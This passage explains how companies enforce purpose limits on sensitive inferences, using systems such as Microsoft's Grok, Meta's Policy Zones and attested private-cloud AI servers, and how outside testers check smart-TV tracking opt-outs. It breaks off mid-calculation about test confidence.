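Ordinary access control grants permissions by role, such as "sleep engineer" or "advertising analyst". Purpose-based access control also depends on the reason for the request. *PuRBAC*, one of several research designs, assigns permissions to roles according to purpose. A sleep engineer could then read the cough counts to repair the morning report but not to plan a sale.

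This works only if the software has the real reason, and normally it has only what someone has entered. A research proposal called Hippocratic databases looks for false reasons by comparing each query with earlier ones made under the same stated purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing point out in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012) that this method can miss violations and flag legitimate queries.

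A more ordinary problem is that an engineer who is allowed to read the sleep table can save query results in a new table, which doesn't automatically inherit the original restrictions. Meta (2024) explains that it used to rely on access lists, which required it to store data for different purposes separately, and on simple checks in its code, which it had to keep auditing as the code changed. This approach stopped working once its purpose limits extended across dozens of systems.

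### Legalease and Grok

A label that travels with the data solves the copying problem, provided that every program respects it. Sen and colleagues built two tools for this at Microsoft. Legalease is a language for writing privacy rules, and Grok is an inventory of what data Bing's analysis programs use. In Legalease, the speaker maker's rule would be:

```
DENY DataType SleepInference
     UseForPurpose Advertising
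```

A rule can have exceptions, and those exceptions can have their own. The language is simple enough for people who don't program much. Twelve Microsoft employees, mostly privacy specialists, read one page of instructions and translated nine policy clauses in about 14 minutes on average, and most of them got each clause right. But a rule that denies "SleepInference, PurchaseHistory" forbids only programs that use both, so an advertising program could still use the sleep data alone.

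Grok maps which programs read and write each column of data. Labelling the columns was harder, because there were tens of millions and nobody had labelled them. The team started by guessing what columns contained from their names. A column with "email" in its name probably contains email addresses, although one called emailResponseRate contained a number. One person spent a week writing search patterns and about 2,500 exceptions. Grok then copied each label to everything that programs computed from the column.

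To check the results, the team identified the items where one correct answer would settle the largest part of the map, and asked 12 groups of developers to verify about 18 each. After these roughly 200 answers, accurate data-type labels covered 60% of the map.

That is a lot of coverage for so little work, but a promise about cough counts could be broken in the other 40%. Sen and colleagues also couldn't measure how many violations Grok missed, because nobody knew the correct label for everything. The purpose labels were even less reliable, because Grok guessed a program's purpose from the team of the person who ran it. If a sleep engineer prepared a customer list for a friend in advertising, Grok would label the work as sleep research. Developers could also deliberately mislead Grok by giving a column an uninformative name.

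Grok used a conservative test for noninterference. It reported a possible violation if any path led from forbidden data to an advertising program, even if the data never changed the program's output. Mapping the data flows took about 20 minutes a day, and checking four weeks of data use took another ten minutes. Grok gave auditors a ranked list of possible violations to investigate, but it didn't stop the programs.

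### The Nest promise and the words people say

To label data, a company must also decide what counts as the same data. Google promises to keep video footage, audio recordings and home sensor readings from its Nest devices separate from advertising, and not to use them to personalise advertisements. But as of November 2025, it also says it may use the text of what people say to its Assistant for that purpose. Google gives the example of a question about the weather, and says users can opt out of personalised advertisements altogether.

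Under Grok's rules, a transcript would inherit the recording's label. To encode the Nest promise, Google would need an exception that removes the label when software turns speech into text. If an owner asks the speaker what helps a cough, the advertising system may then receive the text of the question without Google breaking its promise about audio.

The promise also leaves Google free to use sensor data to tell owners about its services that might interest them, including energy and home safety programmes. Google doesn't count this as personalising advertisements, but an owner who wanted no sales pitches based on sensor readings probably would.

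### One query through Policy Zones

Meta's Policy Zones system checks data labels while programs run and can block the programs. Meta (2025) explains how this works in its data warehouse, using message records as an example. A smart speaker's maker could treat its table of sleep inferences the same way.

Suppose the sleep table has the label SLEEP_DATA, which permits only two purposes: producing sleep reports and testing the cough detector. The purchase table has no such restriction. An engineer who is testing the detector wants to know which households with many coughs also bought throat lozenges:

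```
INSERT INTO cough_buyers
SELECT purchases.household
FROM sleep JOIN purchases
  ON sleep.household = purchases.household
WHERE sleep.coughs > 20
  AND purchases.item = 'throat lozenges'
```

1. A parser works out that the query reads the sleep and purchase tables and writes to cough_buyers.
2. A policy service collects the restrictions on both inputs. The output must be at least as restricted as they are, so cough_buyers needs the label SLEEP_DATA. If the engineer's intention is clear, the system can add the label. Otherwise it shows an error and suggests repairs.
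3. The policy service approves the query and issues a signed token. The service that controls access to the tables checks the token before it allows the reads and the write.
4. A second query tries to copy cough_buyers into ad_audience, a table that the advertising system reads. That table doesn't have the label SLEEP_DATA, so the policy service refuses the write.

The copied table would have had only one column, the household number from the purchase table, which advertising may use. But the query selected only households with more than 20 coughs, so the list would still have revealed the inference. Sen and colleagues handle this by treating every column in a query's filter as one of its inputs.

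If the engineer added SLEEP_DATA to ad_audience, the write would succeed, but the advertising system could no longer read the table, because advertising isn't a permitted purpose.

Meta can legitimately lift a restriction through what it calls reclassification, which stops a label from passing to a result that no longer needs it. Without reclassification, a table that used the sleep data for something as trivial as counting how many speakers were online would stay restricted permanently, and so would everything computed from it. Meta allows reclassification in specified cases, such as after a differentially private calculation or a review by experts. An auditor should ask for the list of reclassifications early on, because a single bad one can remove the restrictions on a whole table.

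The auditor should also ask when the maker began blocking violations. While Meta introduces a new rule, its Policy Zones system can log violations without blocking them. A device maker doing the same could truthfully say that it labels all its sleep data and checks every query, even if some of that data still reached its advertising systems.

### How much of Meta's data do the labels cover?

Meta says Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and examines tens of millions of data flows a day. It doesn't say what share of its data this covers, so outsiders can't compare it with Grok's 60%. Some of the warehouse's programs don't use the query language that the parser understands. Where Policy Zones can't track them, Meta still keeps the data in silos.

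Meta took years to get this far and had to redesign its systems. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists three early approaches that looked sound but had gaps. One passed policies automatically from service to service, another used a single policy for every privacy requirement, and a third put all the checks at one point in front of each data store.

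The most recent account, Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026), is about labeling data correctly in the first place. A column called "age" may hold a person's age or the number of seconds before a computer discards a temporary file. If the label is wrong, every later check is based on that mistake. Fixed rules now settle about 85% of classification requests, and a language model handles the rest with roughly 400 times as much computation. The 85% is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how much of Meta's data is labeled correctly.

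Meta also warns against judging such a classifier by its overall accuracy. Suppose 10 of a maker's 10,000 columns contain health inferences. A classifier that labels every column harmless is 99.9% accurate but misses all ten. The maker should instead report the share of sensitive columns the classifier finds.

These published designs rate about E2 on the E1 to E4 evidence scale. They come from the company that wants people to believe the promise, and they include no outside test of whether forbidden data reaches its advertising.

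### When is a query "for" advertising?

Policy Zones and Grok both need a purpose assigned to each program, and that purpose largely comes from what someone declares or from their job. Tschantz and colleagues tried to define purpose more precisely. In their definition, an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose.

Their example is a hospital doctor who also owns a private practice. The practice has a special test for X-ray images. The doctor sends it a patient's records, which hospital rules allow only for treatment, and earns money from the referral. To decide whether the referral was for treatment, an auditor models the doctor's choices as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description of the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the chances of what happens next. Every plan gets an expected score for the purpose:

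E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …]

Here r(s, a) measures how well action a serves the purpose in situation s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later benefits count for less, and E is the average over random outcomes. A plan is for treatment if it contains no unnecessary steps and no other plan has a higher treatment score.

Suppose a diagnosis is worth 12 points and γ is 0.9. If the X-ray already shows the problem, the doctor can diagnose it in the next step, for 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points. Sending the records first delays the diagnosis by a step and reduces the score to 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. The referral can't be part of the best plan for treatment, so the doctor broke the rule.

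If the X-ray is unclear, the referral is the best plan both for treatment and for making money. The log contains the same actions in the same order whichever plan the doctor had in mind, so more detail about those actions won't reveal which it was.

This definition fits how most people use the word. Tschantz and colleagues described four versions of a similar case to people recruited online and analysed 187 responses. Respondents mostly judged a hospital employee's plan rather than its result. When the employee shared records to treat a patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the employee had obeyed a treatment-only rule. When the employee shared them to save money but the patient got better anyway, 71% said the employee had broken the rule.

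The engineer who looked for coughing households that bought lozenges may be in the doctor's position. Lozenge purchases are a rough check on whether the cough detector works, but the maker could also use the same query to count the customers a cough-syrup campaign could reach. A step that the test didn't need may be evidence of another purpose. If regional totals would have been enough to test the detector, testing doesn't explain why the engineer listed individual households.

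What a log can prove also depends on how the maker words its rule:

| Rule | What a log can show | What a log can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Use the counts only for sleep reports | A violation, if no good plan for sleep reports includes these actions | Compliance, because the same actions may fit another purpose |
| Don't use the counts for advertising | Compliance, if no good plan for advertising includes these actions | A violation, because the same actions may fit a permitted purpose |

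A maker can adopt both rules, and the auditor can then start with actions that fit advertising but not sleep reports. This assumes a complete log and a realistic model of the company, and such a model is much harder to build than a model of one doctor with one X-ray. That difficulty is a good reason to base the public promise on whether the advertisements change, because a tester can look for a difference without working out what an engineer intended.

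### Separate accounts and keys

The maker can avoid many arguments about motives by making it impossible for advertising staff to query the sleep data. It puts the sleep service in its own cloud account and encrypts the tables with a key that only the sleep programs can use. An advertising engineer who gets hold of the files can't read them. The auditor can begin with a short list of the programs that have used the key and the people who can change which programs may use it, instead of tracing every table in the company.

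Meta moved away from this kind of separation because it shares data and code among so many purposes that splitting them was expensive. That is a reasonable objection for a company with millions of datasets, but the speaker's maker may have a dozen tables of sleep data. For a company of that size, separation is probably cheaper than building a labelling system, and safer, because the advertising programs don't have the key even if an engineer forgets a label.

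Separation can fail outside the main tables. The sleep service has to send the counts to the owner's phone, and if the maker's app also contains advertising code, that code may be able to read them there. Backups and customer-support tools need the same separation. The maker should also require two people from different departments to approve any new access to the key, since a single administrator in charge of both accounts can undo the separation in a few minutes.

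### Separate companies and the Fitbit remedy

A separate legal entity adds people with their own duties and a contract that outsiders may be able to enforce, but separation alone does not stop data from moving between companies. LG's televisions send fingerprints of what is on screen directly to its advertising subsidiary. Separation helps most when the company holding the inferences has a different owner, earns nothing from advertising and is barred from selling the data.

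Mergers can remove that protection. In 2019, Google agreed to buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, for $2.1 billion. The European Commission worried that Fitbit's health data would add to Google's already strong position in online advertising, and it approved the purchase in December 2020 on conditions. One condition bars Google from using health and wellness data from Fitbit devices and other wrist-worn wearables for Google Ads if the user is in the European Economic Area. The ban covers search ads, display ads and the services Google sells to other advertising companies, and it also applies to information that users type in themselves.

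Google has to keep the data technically separate from the data it uses for advertising. A monitoring trustee checks this on the Commission's behalf and has access to Google's records, staff, premises and technical information. The conditions last ten years from January 2021, when the purchase was completed, and the Commission can extend the advertising restriction by up to ten more years.

This is stronger than a promise that Google could withdraw by editing a web page, mainly because someone outside the company has a right to inspect it. But it doesn't protect users in the United States, and its wording wouldn't cover a bedroom speaker from another brand. Users can also allow other Google services to use their health data, so the trustee has to monitor what those services pass on. The data may also outlast the restriction, since someone who bought a tracker in 2021 could have ten years of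 sleep records when the first term ends.

### What the labels miss

Labels can now partly close the gap left by trained models. Policy Zones passes the label on training data to the model. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes the same approach for conversations with its AI glasses. Meta traces the data into language model calls, training jobs and saved models, and a training job can start only if its purpose is permitted for all the data it uses. This should stop anyone from training an advertising model on the speaker's cough counts. It won't help with a model trained before the labels existed, unless the maker goes back and finds it.

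Labels also can't reveal an inference drawn from harmless data unless someone has labelled the result, a limit that Sen and colleagues acknowledge in Grok. Suppose a permitted test of the cough detector shows that coughing households tend to buy honey and tissues in the same week. An employee then writes an advertising rule based on those purchases. The rule reads only the purchase table, so every automatic check approves it, although the employee learned the pattern from the sleep data.

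If the sleep and advertising systems use the same household number, a single leaked file can connect them. The maker can give each system its own random numbers and keep the table that links them in the sleep account. Samsung's *Our Efforts to Ensure Responsible Advertising* (2025) describes a related measure, a separate random number for targeted advertising that users can reset. But both systems' logs may still contain the home's IP address and the time of each connection. An advertiser could also guess from login times alone that someone slept badly, for example if they opened the sleep app at 3:10, 3:50 and 4:30 in the morning.

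Inferences are hardest to keep out of advertising when employees pass them on. For example, a sales manager might see a chart of rising cough counts in one city and raise the price of pharmacy advertisements there. Policy Zones can't block this, because no program copied anything from the sleep tables to the advertising system. The maker can keep such charts from anyone who sells or prices advertising and record who opens them, but it also has to stop the employees who do see them from passing on what they saw.

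## Using remote servers that prove what software they run

The sales manager could see a chart of cough counts because the maker's servers held the counts in readable form. A maker that needs servers only because a model is too large for the home can avoid this by using servers whose data its own staff can't read. The bedroom speaker would use these servers only for its hardest job, inferring low mood from speech. A model with 70 billion parameters at four bits each needs 35 GB, which is far too much for a speaker but fits on a single large server chip.

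Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a server needs the unencrypted request before a large model can work on it, so encrypting speech on its way to the server isn't enough to protect it. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues estimate in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025) that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks those methods can handle.

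The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a processor that shields running code and data from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys the operator's software never receives, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. But the program inside the area can read all the data there, so the speaker must also verify which program is running.

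### One request, step by step

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company last revised in October 2026, describes a system that uses such servers to summarise private messages. The bedroom speaker could follow nearly the same steps:

1. The speaker obtains an anonymous token, which shows that it is a genuine speaker but not which one. It connects through a relay that another company runs, so the maker doesn't learn the home's IP address.
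2. The speaker sends a new random number. Software inside the protected area creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key, which never leaves the area.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the random number, a hash of the public key, and a measurement, which is a hash of the software in the area. A hash is a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the original.
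4. The speaker checks the signature, the random number and the public key. It also checks for proof that the measurement appears in a transparency log, a public append-only list of software releases.
5. If every check succeeds, the speaker encrypts the evening's transcript to that machine's key and sends it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
6. The server infers the mood, encrypts the answer for the speaker, and keeps neither the transcript nor the answer.

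The result of step 3 is an attestation, a signed hardware statement of which software a machine is running, which the speaker can check from a distance:

attestation = Sign_chip(measurement, hash of public key, random number)

Without the measurement, the speaker could verify only that the chip was genuine. The hash of the key stops an impostor from presenting a genuine statement with a key of its own, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement. Trail of Bits, a security firm that reviewed Meta's system before its launch, found that it lacked this last protection (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The servers also loaded some settings after the processor had taken the measurement, so a malicious employee could have changed what the program did without changing its measurement. Meta fixed both problems.

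Step 6 depends on how the maker wrote the program. Meta's software for handling requests has no database, so a phone must resend the earlier messages to continue a conversation.

### Logs and reproducible builds

The log makes it hard for the maker to give one household a special version of the software. A maker that wanted to record a particular family could write an altered program, but the family's speaker would not use it unless the program's measurement was in the public log, where an unexplained release might attract attention. This works only if somebody watches the log and everyone sees the same one.

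Many logs use a Merkle tree to make tampering easy to detect. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash covers the whole list. Each round halves the number of hashes, so proving that one release is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Anyone who kept last month's top hash can also check that nobody has rewritten the older entries. Meta's log is a simpler list that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, maintains and signs. Outsiders therefore have to trust Cloudflare, which is one of the findings in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025).

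A log entry shows that a release exists, but not what it does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it belongs to the program on the server. A reproducible build lets anyone compile published source code into exactly the program that the maker shipped. If a researcher compiles the speaker maker's code and the result's measurement matches the one in the log, the published code is the right code. Without a match, the researcher has to work backwards from the compiled program, which is slow and can easily miss something.

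### Apple, Google and Meta compared

All three companies have built systems of this kind for their own AI features. The details for Google are from November 2025.

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips, and since June 2026 also Intel, NVIDIA and Google chips in Google's data centres | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA AI chips |
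| What outsiders can inspect | Compiled programs, and source code for some security software | Hashes of the programs and some open-source parts, with more for auditors whom Google admits | Compiled programs, for researchers whom Meta considers eligible, but not models or system prompts |
| Log | Public, and the user's device checks it | Public list of hashes, but Google's servers check the attestations | Run by Cloudflare, and the user's device checks it |
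| Outside review | An accounting firm examined how Apple prepares the servers | A security firm spent 100 person-days on selected parts | Two security firms reviewed the design and code |
| What the operator can still see | Logs that pass a filter | Anonymous statistics, and the length and timing of messages | Technical logs and metrics, and, at the time of the 2025 review, the length of answers |

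An owner who distrusts the company has reason to look first at who checks the attestation. In Apple's and Meta's systems, the user's device checks it. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a design in which the phone checks only that the server can use a particular secret key. Google's key store lets a server use that key once Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, has checked the server's attestation.

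Anderson and colleagues, a team from NCC Group, a security firm Google hired, concluded that this protects users well against rogue employees. Google itself could still decide to expose the data, for example by having Borg Prime approve a modified server. Anderson and colleagues consider some such power unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware could add a way to extract data. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations, which would make such a decision harder to hide. For the bedroom speaker, though, a company decision is the main risk, because mood data is more likely to be used for advertising if the maker's managers choose to use it than if a technician steals it.

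Apple and Google design some of the chips that attest to what software their servers run, while Meta relies on AMD and NVIDIA. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extra precautions for the servers in Google's data centres. Attestation of any component that could leak user data if compromised must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only list of all the machines, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. According to Google Cloud, the two companies jointly developed the open-source software that hosts Apple's programs. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) calls the details a bit vague but judges the system probably good enough to keep both companies out. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so an auditor should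 ask which ones applied on a given date.

Researchers have broken the protections of some AMD and Intel hardware of this kind. AMD treats some types of attack as outside its technology's scope and releases security patches for flaws within it. Meta says other safeguards can deal with the excluded attacks, and Apple says it doesn't rely on the hardware protections alone.

### What the outside reviewers examined

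Ten NCC Group consultants reviewed Google's system between April and September 2025. They covered its overall design, the encryption between phone and server, the relay that hides IP addresses, the log and the handling of crashes. They did not review the AMD platform or the phone apps. They reported 11 findings, three of medium risk and none higher. Two of these could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory or other resources. The third could let someone inside Google link a person to a request by comparing message times. Google replied that such matching is difficult because so many people use the system at once.

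Some of the consultants' conclusions depended on Google's cooperation. Because they had no direct access to production crash data, Google showed them over a shared screen that a deliberate crash produced no copy of the memory. They couldn't confirm Google's statement that only three programs handle raw user data. They briefly reviewed more than 370 internal services that those programs could contact. Google acknowledged that its limits on such contacts guard only against accidents, since a malicious program could ignore them.

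Apple's review was narrower. In the *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), a standard type of audit report on a company's controls, the accounting firm Ernst & Young judged that Apple's controls over provisioning, or getting servers ready for use, were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. Apple has to track who has had custody of each machine, confirm that its chip is authentic and untampered, and complete five checks before issuing the certificate that identifies it. Staff from three separate Apple teams must take part. These controls matter because an attestation is worth little if someone altered the hardware on its way to the data centre.

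EY gave no opinion on the AI services. The examination left out Apple's devices, requests to ChatGPT, and physical security at three companies whose data centres Apple uses. It ended before Apple expanded into Google's data centres. Readers outside a few named groups must agree not to rely on the report. The report is useful evidence that Apple prepares its servers carefully, and Chung and Badhe credited it with only that.

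Trail of Bits lists 28 issues from a 12-week review of Meta's system, eight of them high-severity. Meta fixed 16 before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight less serious ones unfixed, explaining why. One of the high-severity issues was that outsiders couldn't reproduce the server software. In April 2026, Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility was still difficult.

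*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's builds aren't reproducible either. Apple offers source code for the software that handles attestations and filters logs, a test environment, and rewards for finding flaws, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. For the rest of the software, researchers have only compiled programs, which are hard to read. Dittmar and colleagues worked out how Apple's devices communicate with the servers, then sent their own queries. The answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This would be true if the servers kept nothing, but also if they kept copies of the requests and never used them in an answer.

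### Agents that remember, and other companies' models

Apple's original design handles each request separately. Its servers change their storage encryption keys at every restart, so data written before a restart can't be read afterwards. But an AI agent that works through a task in several steps needs some memory. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) dates a revision of Apple's security guide to 7 July 2026. ConductAtlas' copy of the guide's contents page lists a "Multi-Turn Agent", which keeps a limited amount of data between requests, and a "PCC Agent", which coordinates tools across several servers.

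Chung and Badhe explain that the data is an encrypted cache of the model's work on the conversation so far. Apple's servers can't read it between turns unless the user's device supplies the keys. The design is sensible, but it gives an auditor another store to list and check. If the bedroom speaker used this design, its maker could no longer say that its servers keep nothing. It would have to say something like "our servers keep an encrypted record for up to 24 hours, which only your speaker can unlock". Google seems to be adding memory too, since Trail of Bits lists a September 2026 audit of server-side memory for Google's system.

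Agents also send data to other companies. In 2026, Apple gave developers ways to use other providers' models, and an agent can call outside tools. Apple's promises about its own servers don't automatically cover either. The user can export a report of what went to an outside tool, but Chung and Badhe point out that the report doesn't show whether the user was told beforehand or how long the recipient keeps the data. Meta's white paper now covers web search, which requires the system to write a search query. If someone describes a miserable week and the bedroom speaker searches for "signs of depression", the search company can infer low mood without receiving the transcript. The safest choice for the speaker's maker is to give its mood software no access to outside tools or models.

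### An attested program that chooses an audience

Suppose the maker publishes the following program and runs it on its protected servers:

```
transcript = decrypt(request)
mood = mood_model(transcript)
if mood == "low":
    answer = "audience: wellness offers"
else:
    answer = "audience: general"
send(encrypt(answer))
erase(transcript, mood, answer)
```

The hardware is genuine, the build is reproducible and the measurement is in the log, so all the speaker's checks succeed. The speaker then sends the evening's transcript, gets back "audience: wellness offers" and plays an advertisement for a meditation course. Nobody at the company can read the transcript or the answer, so the maker has kept its promise that staff can't see the speech, but it has broken its promise not to use the speech for advertising.

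An attestation proves which code ran, but somebody has to read that code to judge whether its purpose is acceptable. Meta says in its white paper that hardware protection helps it enforce purpose limitation by "ensuring the valid and correct code is being run". That is true only if Meta's definition of correct code already rules out the forbidden purpose. Chung and Badhe likewise warn that an attestation doesn't show that a program uses data appropriately for its task.

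Anyone who can read code would spot the problem here within a minute. It would be much harder to find if the maker moved the rule into a system prompt, the standing instructions for a language model. Meta keeps its system prompts private and logs only their hashes, so outsiders can tell when a prompt changes but can't read it. NCC Group's *WhatsApp Message Summarization Report* (2025) included prompt templates in its review of Meta's system, but Meta may have changed them since. A maker could also train the rule into the model, where even a reviewer with the whole model might not find it.

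The maker can break the promise even if the server program is harmless. Suppose the program returns only "low mood", for a chart the owner asked for. Once the speaker has decrypted the answer, the server's attestation no longer covers it, and advertising software on the speaker may be able to read it. Ruling that out requires evidence about the speaker's own software, which could include an attestation from the speaker.

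A maker that wants its server to support a promise not to use inferences for advertising should publish the server's prompts and source code and make the build reproducible. It should also restrict the server's answers to a fixed format that has no room for an audience label, such as a mood score from 0 to 10.

The maker also has to hide the size and timing of messages. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's system added no padding, so an observer could estimate a request's length from its encrypted size. The speaker's transcript might be 2 KB after a quiet evening and 40 KB after a long argument. The speaker could pad every transcript to 64 KB and send one at 3 a.m. each night, even when nobody has spoken. This would use about 23 MB a year, and the maker would receive the same traffic whether people had argued all evening or nobody was home.

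## Testing a device from outside

Outsiders can test a maker's privacy promises without its help. Recording a device's traffic tests the promise that inferences stay on the device, and comparing advertisements tests the promise that inferences are not used for advertising. Anyone with a spare computer can record the traffic, which for many household devices varies with what they are doing. However, padding the traffic to hide an event in the home, such as an argument, from an eavesdropper also hides it from a tester.

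### Recording what a device sends

Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, describe a procedure that should work for most connected devices. They used it on Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States to study ACR, the software that identifies what is playing. A tester could adapt it to the bedroom speaker like this:

1. Give the device its own network. Anselmi and colleagues connected each television to a separate computer, which acted as its Wi-Fi access point and saved all its traffic. Before starting, the tester writes down the software version, region, account and settings.
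2. Start recording, then switch the device on. Most devices look up their servers' addresses in the first few seconds. These lookups connect bare numbers to names such as "acr-eu-prd.samsungcloud.tv".
3. Script the stimulus. In the television tests, a computer used a phone as a remote control, ran one activity for an hour, and checked that the activity had really happened. The speaker would get an hour of recorded coughs, or an hour of other noises.
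4. Change one setting and repeat the run with everything else the same.
5. Run every combination many times, in random order, so that a software update halfway through doesn't affect only one side of the comparison.
6. Group the traffic by destination, and compare how much goes to each and how often.

Anselmi and colleagues switched off all the advertising and tracking options together, six of them on the Samsung televisions. This is a fair test of whether an owner can stop the traffic, but it doesn't show which setting stopped it. Finding that out means changing one setting at a time, which is slower.

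Their measurements show why the volume of traffic matters as well as its destination. The table gives the kilobytes exchanged with one ACR server for each brand, in Britain, with tracking allowed.

| What the television was doing | LG | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Showing its home page | 265 | None recorded |
| Playing an antenna broadcast | 4,760 | 441 |
| Streaming the maker's own channels | 263 | 9 |
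| Streaming Netflix or YouTube | 264 | 9 |
| Displaying a laptop or games console over HDMI | 4,297 | 205 |
| Mirroring a phone or laptop over Wi-Fi | 266 | 30 |

The LG television contacted its ACR server in all six situations, so a tester who checked only for contact would have concluded that recognition never stopped. But the television exchanged about 18 times as much data when playing a broadcast as when showing its home page. The small, steady amount is probably maintenance traffic, and the rest is probably fingerprints of what was playing. In the American tests, the makers' own channels also produced heavy traffic, so results from one country may not hold in another.

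Deciding which destinations to count takes the most judgement. Anselmi and colleagues kept every domain with "acr" in its name. They checked that public blocklists classed these domains as tracking, that the televisions contacted them at regular intervals, and that the contact changed after an opt-out. This is sensible, but it would miss an ACR server without "acr" in its name. Counting a domain as ACR partly because contact with it stops after an opt-out also makes opt-outs look more effective than they are.

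With that reservation, they found that once they had opted out, neither brand's TVs contacted any of the ACR domains in either country, whether or not anyone had logged in.

### Twelve televisions after an opt-out

In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University in Boston published *Watching the Watchers*, a much larger test led by Ilgar Mammadov. They ran 5,943 experiments on 12 televisions from 10 makers, with eight operating systems that cover about 95% of the US market. Mediasat's *Opting out of smart TV tracking doesn’t always work, study finds* (2026) lists the situations they tested: antenna broadcasts, video over HDMI, the makers' own streaming apps, other companies' apps, and standby. In each situation, the team compared traffic to suspected ACR servers when tracking was on with traffic after they opted out.

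Infobae's *Desactivar el rastreo no basta* (2026) and Infobae's *Apagar el rastreo del Smart TV no sirve en Samsung y Vizio* (2026) give the results for seven of the eight systems:

| Operating system | ACR-like traffic after opting out |
|---|---|
| Samsung Tizen | All 30 tests of Samsung's own streaming service, 41 of 60 antenna tests and 18 of 30 HDMI tests, plus a little during Netflix, YouTube and Tubi |
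| Vizio OS | Every situation, with no observable reduction |
| Roku OS, on Roku and TCL televisions | During The Roku Channel, Roku's own streaming service, plus 9 of 90 antenna tests on TCL equipment |
| LG webOS | None |
| Amazon Fire TV | None |
| Google TV, on a Sony television | None |
| Vidaa, on a Supersonic television | None |

Roku discloses in its policies that the opt-out doesn't cover its own service. TCL's televisions repeat this in the settings menu, where an owner might see it, but Roku's don't. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (2026) also reports that Roku keeps the data it collected before the opt-out and may still share it. A traffic test can't detect either, because the data has already left the home.

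Almost all the traffic was encrypted, which limits what the other results can prove. Qazinform's *Smart TVs may keep tracking viewers* quotes the paper's caution about possible privacy violations: "we cannot know for certain without access to payload content".

The evidence against Samsung is stronger than the evidence against Vizio. According to CNews' *Шпион в каждом доме* (2026), some systems, including Samsung's, use server names that contain "acr" or the name of an ACR supplier. Samsung told The Verge that its televisions stop collecting viewing data immediately after an opt-out and that it deletes what it has already collected, but the traffic only fell and didn't stop. Its persistence depended on what the television was showing, whereas a routine connection check would presumably occur at the same rate for a broadcast and a streaming channel.

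Vizio's traffic went to Amazon Kinesis, a general-purpose cloud service for receiving streams of data, so an observer can infer little about the contents from the destination. Cybernews' *Your “no” means nothing* notes that the television sent this traffic in every run, even while idle on its home screen. The traffic could come from recognition software that never switches off, or it could be routine diagnostic and performance data, as Vizio says. The consent screens can also be confusing. *Testing Smart TV Tracking* found that an owner of another Vizio television who had agreed to share usage data could withdraw only by resetting the whole set. The researchers didn't conclude that Vizio had broken its 2017 settlement with the FTC over viewing data.

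Mammadov thought it unlikely that a company would collect such data and then throw it away, because doing so would waste the owner's bandwidth and the company's server capacity. The argument is reasonable, but in 2013 LG said it had done more or less that with data from its own televisions.

### Why the two studies disagree about Samsung

Anselmi and colleagues found that Samsung's opt-out worked, and the Northeastern team found that it often didn't. Luck is a poor explanation. Anselmi and colleagues tested antenna and HDMI after opting out, both logged in and logged out, in two countries, which makes at least four runs of each. If their televisions had behaved like the one at Northeastern, the chance of seeing no traffic in any of the eight runs would have been

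(19/60)⁴ × (12/30)⁴ ≈ 0.00026

or about 1 in 4,000. It is more likely that the model, the software version or the region made the difference.

The July 2026 tests in *Testing Smart TV Tracking* found that a Samsung S95F playing Netflix sent regular bursts of traffic to an ACR server, and that these bursts stopped when the testers withdrew consent. The Northeastern team found only a little traffic in some situations, including Netflix, so the two results could both be right.

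Mammadov expects tests of more televisions with the same operating systems to confirm the findings, because makers build ACR into the operating system. This is plausible for televisions sold at the same time, but the Samsung results suggest that it may not hold across two years of software updates. A buyer who wants to rely on a test should check that it covered the same model, software version and country.

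### When a tester can read the traffic

Vidaa's opt-out worked, but with tracking on, its televisions sent their recognition results unencrypted, so the researchers could read them. Each message contained a permanent identifier for the television, its time zone, the app or channel, the type of input and an audio fingerprint.

The messages went to a server connected with Unruly, an advertising platform, and the server didn't require a password. In about three hours, using a laptop, the researchers received more than 57 million results from over a million televisions. The system sorted programmes into 82 categories, including health and medicine, politics and religion. Vidaa has since required a login, but in early November its televisions were still sending the messages unencrypted.

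Unencrypted messages are the best evidence for a tester, since they show exactly what leaves the home. But they are much worse for the owner than encrypted tracking, because other people can read them too. A maker that wants outsiders to check its traffic should publish the message format and let owners see their devices' messages before encryption.

### What thirty quiet runs show

Suppose a tester plays coughs to the bedroom speaker in 30 separate runs and sees no leak. This doesn't show that the speaker never leaks. If each run has the same probability p of a leak, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

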